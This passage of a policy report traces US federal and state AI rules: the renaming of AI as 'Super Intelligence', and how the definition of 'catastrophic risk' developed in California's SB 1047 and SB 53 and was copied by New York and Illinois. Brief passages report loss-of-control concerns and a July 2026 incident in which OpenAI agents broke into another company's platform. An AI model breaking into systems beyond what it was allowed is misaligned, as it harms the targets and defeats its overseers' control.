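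The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These rules protect the government as a customer and do not apply to a developer that sells only to the public.

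### Did the concern return, or only part of it?

On one reading, the federal government dropped its concern about dangerous models in January 2025, then resumed much of the work as "national security" because the administration disliked the word "safety." The Action Plan lists nearly the same weapons as Biden's order. CAISI tests frontier models for several of the same dangers as the institute it replaced, and the military memorandum requires systems that people can control. Fudan University (2026), in an analysis of the two June documents, concludes that the administration still preferred innovation and light regulation. That is compatible with this reading, since the same officials could want both fast development and early warning of the most dangerous abilities.

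On the other reading, only cyber risk returned. It is the only danger for which Trump's orders create a category of models, a test and a procedure. Biological weapons appear in a plan of recommendations, and loss of control appears in rules for government purchases. The timing also suggests a narrow motive, because the order followed a model that could attack the software that banks and agencies run on, and there had been no comparable demonstration for pathogens.

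The second reading describes the executive orders better, while the first describes the wider set of federal texts. The orders matter more for judging what survived, because a recommendation without an order behind it depends on an official choosing to act on it. Cyber risk and loss of control are also harder to separate than the June order implies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform, which was both a cyberattack and a failure of control. A test of cyber capabilities can show that a model is able to carry out such a break-in, but not whether it will do so without being asked.

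### "Super Intelligence"

"Superintelligence" was an alarming term in the AI risk debate before the US government officially adopted it. It usually means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he warned that people might be unable to control such a system.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he planned to rename AI. On 29 September he signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order also says the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting, as quoted in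 Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

The order's new term, Super Intelligence, covers the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. That section covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including a spam filter. Biden's 2023 order, Trump's January 2025 order and the military memorandum all rely on the same section, so the legal definition of AI stayed the same even as the terms changed.

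A president cannot amend that definition without Congress. According to the lawyer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, the order applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislation that would define Super Intelligence and perhaps change the existing references to AI.

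The reasons in the order are all positive. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's references to "limitless opportunities" and to systems that "amplify human ingenuity". Trump came closer to the older meaning in December, when he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it. The passages of the order that Giella quotes contain no such caution. Around that time, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the same word to warn that humanity could hardly keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than people.

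The White House paired the order with a voluntary accord signed the same day. Reports differ on who signed the accord, which adds no legal duty.

Giella found that federal agencies had mostly complied, but that the State Department, for instance, described one programme as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times later on the same page. In California, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. The state's law on catastrophic risk would be harder to apply if regulators and companies used different names for the same technology.

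The word "superintelligence" has therefore entered official use without its original warning. It is also now harder to use for that warning in a federal document, because the official definition covers even spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models close to superintelligence in the original sense. Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence in the same week, and under the order's definition such a ban would cover every AI system in the country.

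## How California's drafts moved from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

California took two years and three bills to write SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, and the drafters changed the central term several times. The Legislature publishes each amended version of a bill, so most of these changes are easy to date to within a few weeks. The reasons are harder to establish because committee staff, who explained many amendments in writing, seldom said why one word had replaced another.

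The table shows the main versions that contained a definition. "Causal link" means the connection each draft required between a model and the damage.

| Version | Term | Casualties | Damage | Causal link | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Hazardous capability | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes by a model | The harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model | Rule out the capability, or adopt strict safeguards |
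| SB 1047, June 2024 | Critical harm | Mass casualties, for all the listed harms | $500 million, as before | The model causes or enables the harm | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Critical harm | Mass casualties | $500 million | "Caused or materially enabled" | Take reasonable care; withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, March 2025 | Critical risk | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | "Will result in" | Protect whistleblowers |
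| SB 53, July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "Materially contribute to", through a "dangerous capability" | Publish a safety protocol; report incidents |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Materially contribute to", through listed conduct in a single incident | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; report incidents |

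### SB 294: a plan without definitions

The first bill, SB 294, was an "intent bill", which announces what the Legislature hopes to do but creates no duties. In its September 2023 press release for the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Senator Scott Wiener's office warned that future language models could make it easier to cause "large-scale societal harm", for instance with biological or chemical weapons. The release gave no figure for deaths or damage.

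The plan would have required developers above a certain level of computing power to disclose which dangers they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs. They would also have faced "strong liability" if they failed to take appropriate precautions. SB 1047 developed the liability idea further, and SB 53 kept mainly the disclosure requirements.

According to the release, Wiener's office consulted the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, while developing the bill. The release also calls on AI labs to "practice responsible scaling", a phrase that Anthropic used for its own policy in the same month. It does not credit anyone with the phrase, but it shows that the drafters were in contact with people who were then working on such policies.

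### "Hazardous capability"

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In this first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the central term was "hazardous capability". It meant that people could use a model to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without it:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties;
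- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

"Critical harm" was already in the bill, but only as a short name for the harms on this list.

Before training a large model, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If so, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If not, the developer needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. It also could not begin training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

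This standard was demanding because it concerned what a model might be able to do rather than what anyone had done with it. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts retrained the model to bring it out. Developers would therefore have had to make a sworn prediction about a model that did not yet exist.

The February text also suggests that California took its compute threshold from President Biden's order rather than from *Frontier AI Regulation*. The bill used the order's figure for computing clusters as well, 10^20 operations per second, and two matching thresholds make it much more likely that the drafters consulted the order.

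By 8 April, the California Legislature had softened the duty without changing the list of harms. A developer that made a good-faith error in ruling out a hazardous capability would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the stricter rules.

### "Critical harm" and reasonable care

By June the bill had dropped the term "hazardous capability" and listed the harms directly under "critical harm". The version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also added mass casualties to the items on cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, which had covered only financial damage. Under the February text, a cyberattack that killed thousands of hospital patients but did little financial damage would have qualified only under the catch-all for comparable threats.

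The committee's amendments also removed an exemption that gave developers lighter duties if they showed in advance that a model was harmless. Every developer of a covered model would need a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In August, legislators relaxed this standard to "reasonable care" in the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). This is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, where a court asks how carefully someone behaved. A company can take reasonable care and still be wrong about its model, whereas "assurance" suggests that the company must vouch for the result.

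The August definition was also more precise about cause. A model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. For cyberattacks, the model had to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion replaced the February test of whether the model made the harm much easier to cause. But the bill never specified how many deaths amounted to "mass casualties".

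Some duties in the August version were still strict. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version.

The February draft allowed penalties for any violation, but preventive court orders only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text limits civil penalties to violations that cause death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that pose an imminent threat to public safety, but it puts no such limit on court orders to stop a violation. Brookings described one amendment, which Anthropic had requested, as allowing the state to sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, but the final text is less restrictive than that.

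The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat violations. Since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation was always above $10 million. A court could also award damages.

### The argument over SB 1047

SB 1047 would have been the first American law to make developers of large models test them for safety, according to Fortune (2024). Government Technology named Google, Meta and the start-up investor Y Combinator among the bill's critics.

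Opponents thought the harms too speculative to justify a law. Committee staff who supported the bill had made that objection easier to argue by describing the bill's target as "models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A legislature regulating such models must rely on predictions, and if these are wrong, it will have slowed useful research for nothing. Wiener replied that the aim was to "get ahead of the risks instead of waiting for the risks to play out". In the 2023 press release, he had compared AI with social media, which he thought society had adopted widely before anyone evaluated the risks.

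Neither side could win this argument with the evidence then available. How much evidence a law needs also depends on what it requires. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a duty to publish a safety plan wastes some staff time, but a ban on releasing a model could keep a company's main product off the market. SB 1047 contained both kinds of requirement, so its supporters needed stronger evidence than disclosure alone would have required.

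The objection about open models concerned the shutdown requirement. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and retrain them, and the developer cannot take them back. The February bill defined a full shutdown to include all copies and retrained versions, no matter who had them, which critics could read as requiring a remote off-switch in every downloaded model. The committee answered that a developer had to be able to shut down only the models it controlled, and the bill's text later reflected this.

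This answer dealt with the off-switch, but a developer still had to take reasonable care that versions made by other people did not pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard when strangers can retrain the model. Under the August text, anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would count as the developer of the new version. The original developer remained responsible for smaller changes, so the bill would still have made open release riskier than keeping a model private.

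The start-ups' objection had the clearest effect on the wording. In February the bill had no cost threshold and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models that performed about as well. As training methods improved, a small company could eventually have matched the 2024 frontier on a modest budget and come under the law. The later threshold of $100 million in training costs prevented this. Start-ups that built products on other companies' open models could still have suffered if the bill had discouraged those companies from publishing their weights.

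The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate followed the next day. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported that the bill had drawn both criticism and praise from national figures. By then people were using three adjectives for the same danger: "critical" in the bill, "severe" in the headline, and "catastrophic" in the committee staff's writing.

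### What Newsom rejected and what he accepted

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) used the committee's adjective, writing "catastrophic harm" twice and never using the bill's defined term, "critical harm". The message also includes the phrase "the risk of catastrophic harm", which is close to "catastrophic risk", the term California adopted the following year.

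Newsom objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that focusing on only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also said the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not people used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

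These complaints imply different laws. The first suggests testing what models of any size can do, which would have brought more developers under the bill. The second suggests regulating uses, as the European Commission had first proposed in 2021. Neither supports weaker duties. Read literally, the message calls for a law broader in some ways than SB 1047, although the companies that opposed the bill wanted less regulation.

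Newsom did agree with Wiener that the state had to act before a catastrophe. In his message, he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the view that California had no role in addressing national-security risks. He wrote that a state law might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of how their abilities were developing.

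The reasons a governor gives in a veto message may not be the ones that led to the veto. The bill Newsom signed a year later is a better guide to what he would accept.

### "Trust, but verify"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to work out how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June.

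*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, acknowledges that the group endorsed no particular bill. The group recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", in which companies would largely decide for themselves how to manage the risks but would have to disclose what they did and let others check it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report at length in its analysis of SB 53. The group based its case for disclosure on the history of tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about what their models can do. The group suggested requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily.

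The group also recommended that legislators consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The committee presented its definition of catastrophic risk as applying this idea, because each item on the list describes something that used to require an expert.

The committee's evidence shows how hard it is to establish marginal risk. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialised training used chatbots to look for ways to make a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour they had four candidates and detailed protocols. The committee reported no comparison with students who had only a search engine, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The working group relied more on the companies' own tests. It concluded that evidence of help for novices with weapons, and of possible loss of control, had grown even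 since its March draft.

The group warned against basing thresholds on a single measure and pointed to the flexibility of the EU's AI Act. It wanted the state to have a way to change both the measure it chose and the threshold number as technology advanced.

### From "critical risk" to "catastrophic risk"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was a placeholder when Wiener introduced it on 7 January. Its one operative sentence declares an intention to establish safeguards for "frontier models" and mentions the working group's findings as a possible basis.

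By the end of March 2025, SB 53 had become a bill to protect whistleblowers and create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. This version, the California Legislature's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), introduced the term "critical risk". It defined the term as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

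California replaced "harm" with "risk" before it replaced "critical" with "catastrophic". It probably made the first change because the new bill's purpose was to protect whistleblowers. An employee who reports a danger in time is reporting a risk, because the harm hasn't happened yet. SB 1047 also protected whistleblowers, but its term was "critical harm", so it had to describe what they were reporting as "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm".

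The March draft also replaced the undefined "mass casualties" with a number, included serious injuries, and doubled the damage threshold. It dropped the catch-all for comparable harms, and later versions did not restore it.

On 8 July Wiener expanded the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* identifies the expanded version as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It replaced "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk". Nobody gave a reason, although Newsom's use of "catastrophic" had made it the safer word to use in another bill sent to him. A more practical reason may be that the July draft also introduced "critical safety incidents", which included events far short of a disaster, such as the theft of a model's weights. Using "critical" for the large-scale risks as well would have been confusing.

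The required causal link also became looser. In the March draft, a model's development or use had to "result in" the deaths or damage, but in the July draft it only had to "materially contribute" to them. Under the July wording, a developer whose model supplied one important step in making a weapon would find it harder to argue that someone else had caused the disaster.

Wiener's office said the new provisions would "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers", and its press release linked to the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. This is the most direct evidence that the summit commitments influenced California's law. The Assembly committee said SB 53 also drew on SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, which supports the idea that California took the phrase "designed for generality of output" from the European Parliament's draft.

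### What changed between July and September 2025

In mid-July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mostly strengthened the bill. It added a duty to report imminent threats within 24 hours and a requirement for yearly outside audits, which would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. To protect start-ups, it limited the duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

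The opposite happened shortly before the final votes. The committee's September analysis attributes a long list of changes to "opposition concerns". The table compares the bill after the July amendments with the version of 5 September.

| Provision | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Events that count together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
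| Cyberattacks | The model carries out or assists an attack | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Revenue above which the heaviest duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from a company's own use of its models | Published | Summarised for the state in confidence |
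| Changes to which developers the law covers | By the Attorney General | By the Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

Legislators made these changes quickly. On 20 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee was still describing a bill with audits. By 2 September, the revenue threshold had reached $500 million, according to the Assembly's floor analysis. The committee's staff cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

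The lower casualty figure is the main exception to the narrowing. The committee's list of changes does not include it, and there is no recorded explanation for it. An event can now count as a catastrophe with 1/200 as many deaths as the disaster that Bostrom and Cirkovic considered too small for their book on global catastrophic risks.

Another change to the definition partly offsets the lower figure. Suppose an AI agent attacked 20 hospitals over several months and six patients died at each. Under the July wording, the attacks could count as one course of conduct with 120 deaths. Under the September wording, a developer could argue that they were 20 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

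The drafters had also rewritten the separate definition of "dangerous capability" and folded it into "catastrophic risk". In July a model could qualify if it assisted a cyberattack, but by September it had to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used step-by-step help from a model to bring down a power grid, the loss would apparently fall outside the definition, however large. SB 1047 had covered precise instructions for such an attack. This change may be the most important narrowing, but the committee mentioned it only under "narrowing and refining various definitions".

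Most of the new exemptions are easier to defend. A fall in the value of shares no longer counts as damage. Without that exemption, even a minor incident at a large listed company could count as more than $1 billion in damage because of the fall in its market value. Lawful activity by the federal government is also exempt. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text, has a narrower exemption for public information than SB 1047 did. It applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer is not exempt just because a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous instructions.

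The July bill required developers to write, implement and publish a safety protocol. The September bill made their duties firmer by adding that they must "comply with" it, so a developer that doesn't follow its published protocol breaks the law.

### From liability to disclosure

The shutdown provisions show how far developers' duties had changed since 2024. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled. In July 2025 the Assembly committee wanted them to disclose whether they could, which it described as "a disclosure requirement only". By September the list of required disclosures no longer included this.

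The two bills would also lead to different cases in court. If a frontier model gave a group expert help with a pathogen and 500 people died, the Attorney General could have argued under SB 1047 that the developer failed to take reasonable care to prevent the deaths, and sought damages and a penalty based on the cost of training. Under SB 53, the state would ask whether the developer had published a framework, followed it, described the model's risks honestly and reported the incident on time. A developer that had done all of this would owe no penalty under the act, even if a more careful company would have withheld the model.

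The victims' families could still sue under California's general negligence law, which the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised in its analysis of SB 1047. SB 53 did not add a new duty of care for AI developers. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, so the law depends heavily on reputation and on how others use the information developers disclose.

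The change from "harm" to "risk" fits this change of duty, because a claim for damages is based on harm that has happened, while a published plan has to describe what might happen. But California could have adopted the word "risk" and still kept a strict duty. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk", and the EU requires companies to reduce "systemic risk" as well as write about it.

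Supporters of disclosure can argue that a regulator with no record of how companies test their models would struggle to prove a lack of reasonable care, and that published frameworks let courts and legislators compare developers' practices. The weakness is that each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. According to the Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and asks developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

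### Which objections changed the text

Start-ups and smaller companies benefited the most from the redrafting. The February 2024 draft had no threshold meant to protect them. Later versions set one at $100 million in training costs, then $100 million in revenue, and finally $500 million in revenue. Developers that exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still have to publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. The complaint about open models became much weaker once SB 53 dropped developers' duty to prevent harm from versions of their models made by other people.

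Lawmakers responded to the argument that the harms were speculative by changing developers' duties far more than the definition. The final text still covers weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and loss of control, but developers no longer have to give the state proof or assurances about them. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it.

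Newsom's objection had little effect on SB 53, which does not cover the small, specialised models his veto message warned about. The bill still identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and its second test, revenue, measures the size of the company. One of the committee's examples is an AI system for designing drugs, which researchers altered in 2022 to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A model built only for that task would not be a foundation model under the bill, so its developer would have no duties. Biden's order had set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but California did not copy it.

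SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department can also suggest criteria based on what models can do. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation, but under SB 53 only the Legislature can act on the department's advice. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It became law on 29 September, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

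## How New York, Illinois and other states copied the definition

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law that September. The two bills covered the same subject, but the RAISE Act's central term was "critical harm". In March 2026 New York replaced that term with California's "catastrophic risk", and Illinois adopted the same definition in July. The published texts show exactly which words the states copied, but not always why.

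### New York's first version

The June bill also drew on California, but its source was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) uses SB 1047's term "critical harm" and its phrase "caused or materially enabled". New York improved on SB 1047's definition by giving a casualty figure instead of just "mass casualties".

| | New York, June 2025 | California, and later New York and Illinois |
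|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Casualties | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Causal link | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute to" |
| Crimes by an unsupervised model | Any crime in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft; cyberattacks also count |
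| Evading human control | Not a separate route | A separate route |
| Must be a single incident | No | Yes |

The June bill also limited when harm done by a person using a model could be attributed to the developer. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a narrower standard than California's.

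The new definition broadened New York's law by roughly halving the casualty threshold and loosening the causal link, but narrowed it by shortening the list of crimes. Arson, for instance, is a crime under New York's penal law but is not on California's list.

### Why New York changed

After failing to stop the bill in the legislature, trade groups turned to Governor Kathy Hochul. In November 2025, NetChoice and others were pressing her to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). On 9 December, she sent legislators a marked-up copy that crossed out the entire bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the replacement text copied SB 53 almost verbatim.

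New York's procedure gave Governor Hochul considerable leverage. A governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second one with negotiated changes, known as "chapter amendments". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes this practice and relays reports that Hochul had threatened a veto unless she got California's text. She signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. By its terms, the June bill took effect 90 days after she signed it, so New York apparently had a law on "critical harm" in force for about a week.

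Hochul gave uniformity as her reason, saying in a statement that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). AI companies and start-ups had been asking for much the same thing. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

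Money may have mattered too, though this is harder to show. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a political fund called Leading the Future began advertising against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, quotes an anonymous source whose "gut reaction" was that the fund had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that campaign donations affected her decisions. Hochul also received donations from both sides. The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had held fundraisers for her, and that Bores had held one that raised $250,000.

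The threat of federal override is the least certain of the explanations. President Trump had announced he would sign an order to establish "One Rulebook" for AI, and he signed it on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her changes. Matching California made it harder to complain that every state was writing its own rules, and some people had already suggested SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. But Hochul publicly blamed the federal government for doing too little, not for threatening New York, so the evidence for this explanation is mainly the dates.

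Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, treated California's law as a minimum, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). They won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. They lost the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as well as coverage of "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Lapowsky's sources said that coverage was meant to ensure the law applied to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bores still saw the outcome as proof that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

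City & State and Lapowsky describe bargaining over deadlines, fines and which companies to cover, but not over whether the threshold for a catastrophe should be 50 casualties or 100. The sponsors had little reason to resist the new term, since a New York State Senate press release had already used the phrase "catastrophic risks" in June, when the bill still said "critical harm".

### What the wording reveals

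The new definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the same as California's except that it spells out the numbers. The June bill had referred to crimes in New York's penal law. The amendment instead lists California's crimes, ending with "theft, including theft by false pretense", although New York's penal law generally calls that offence larceny.

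New York's drafters changed the text around the definition. California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" a list of safety matters, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. California's legislative findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks, but New York's omit the examples. California's last finding reads "more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. New York changed the "but", which concedes that transparency is not enough, to "and".

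These edits to the findings impose no duties, but they show that the drafters read California's text closely enough to change a conjunction but left the definition of catastrophic risk unchanged.

New York also kept the phrase "designed for generality of output" from California's definition of a foundation model. The phrase probably came from the European Parliament and is now in the laws of three American states.

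### Illinois joins

Illinois copied the definition more quickly and with much less contention. SB 315 began in January 2025, and its first floor amendment replaced all of the original text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). On 19 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed another full replacement, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 two days later, and the House then passed it 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

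Several Illinois legislators had been working from California's law. One rival bill copied the law's findings almost word for word. Another, *SB3312*, would have set up a public computing resource called "ILCompute", named after California's CalCompute.

The version that passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, combines parts of the California and New York laws. Developers must describe how they "approach" risks, as in California, and report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York. The act defines catastrophic risk as both of those laws do, including the reference to false pretense. It also requires yearly independent audits, which neither of the other laws does. The New York bill that passed in June 2025 did not require an audit either. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists an audit among the provisions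 that the later amendment removed, but MultiState traces the removal to an earlier amendment.

The same advocacy group appears to have worked on both the California and Illinois bills. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) names Scott Wisor of "Secure AI" as one of the advocates who helped shape the Illinois bill. This group is apparently the Secure AI Project, which sponsored California's SB 53.

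OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Both companies would have preferred a federal law, but Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that "aligned frameworks" in Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel". This is consistent with the view that large developers cared more about having uniform rules than about avoiding rules altogether. In Dougherty's account, TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits rather than the definition, arguing that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards to guide them.

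The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the harms were already real, citing a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a municipal water utility in which people had used AI systems. Neither example clearly fits the definition he was defending. A shooting involves no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Didech may have just wanted vivid examples, but they suggest that legislators can vote for a definition without having in mind what it covers.

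### One definition, three votes

Because the three states share a definition, a developer can assess catastrophic risk once and use the result in all of them, and a court in one state can look to rulings in another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared template an effective national standard. According to Dougherty, lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market but only about 20% of the population.

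The votes are good evidence that the term "catastrophic risk" had become acceptable across parties, at least in Illinois, where only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill. But they do little to show that the three legislatures each examined the danger and arrived at the same thresholds. All three laws now contain California's unexplained casualty figure of 50 and the same gap for cyberattacks that a model only helps people carry out.

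The legislatures did use their own judgment about duties. New York shortened a deadline, and Illinois imposed audits over industry objections. They may have kept California's definition because they agreed with it, or because changing it would have lost them the companies' support and the appeal of a common standard. The texts don't show which. The definitions could later diverge, since both states wrote the definition out in full instead of referring to California's law. If California amends its definition, the other two will keep the old one until their legislatures act.

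In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), the start-up lobby group Engine accepts that a template shared between states may suit the largest developers, but warns that it also affects the small companies that build on their models.

### Bills in other states

Bills on frontier models have been a small share of state AI legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) put "frontier/foundation" bills at 2.9% of those it tracked in 2025, compared with 14.6% on government use of AI and 11.7% on automated decisions and high-risk systems. If the smallest category in the report's chart, at 0.4%, was a single bill, about seven of the bills were on frontier models.

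The Carnegie Endowment (July 2025) compared early bills in California, New York and Michigan, which differed a good deal. New York's would have barred some AI model releases, while Michigan's, from Republican representative Sarah Lightner, relied on transparency, whistleblower protection and outside audits.

California's law became the usual starting point for bills in the 2026 sessions. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, listed bills on catastrophic risks from foundation models in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Massachusetts' S. 2630 reproduced California's text, while most of the others added to it. Of the six states, only Illinois had enacted such a law by early July 2026. The states that had enacted such laws, including California, were large and had Democratic governors.

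### The comparison with Colorado

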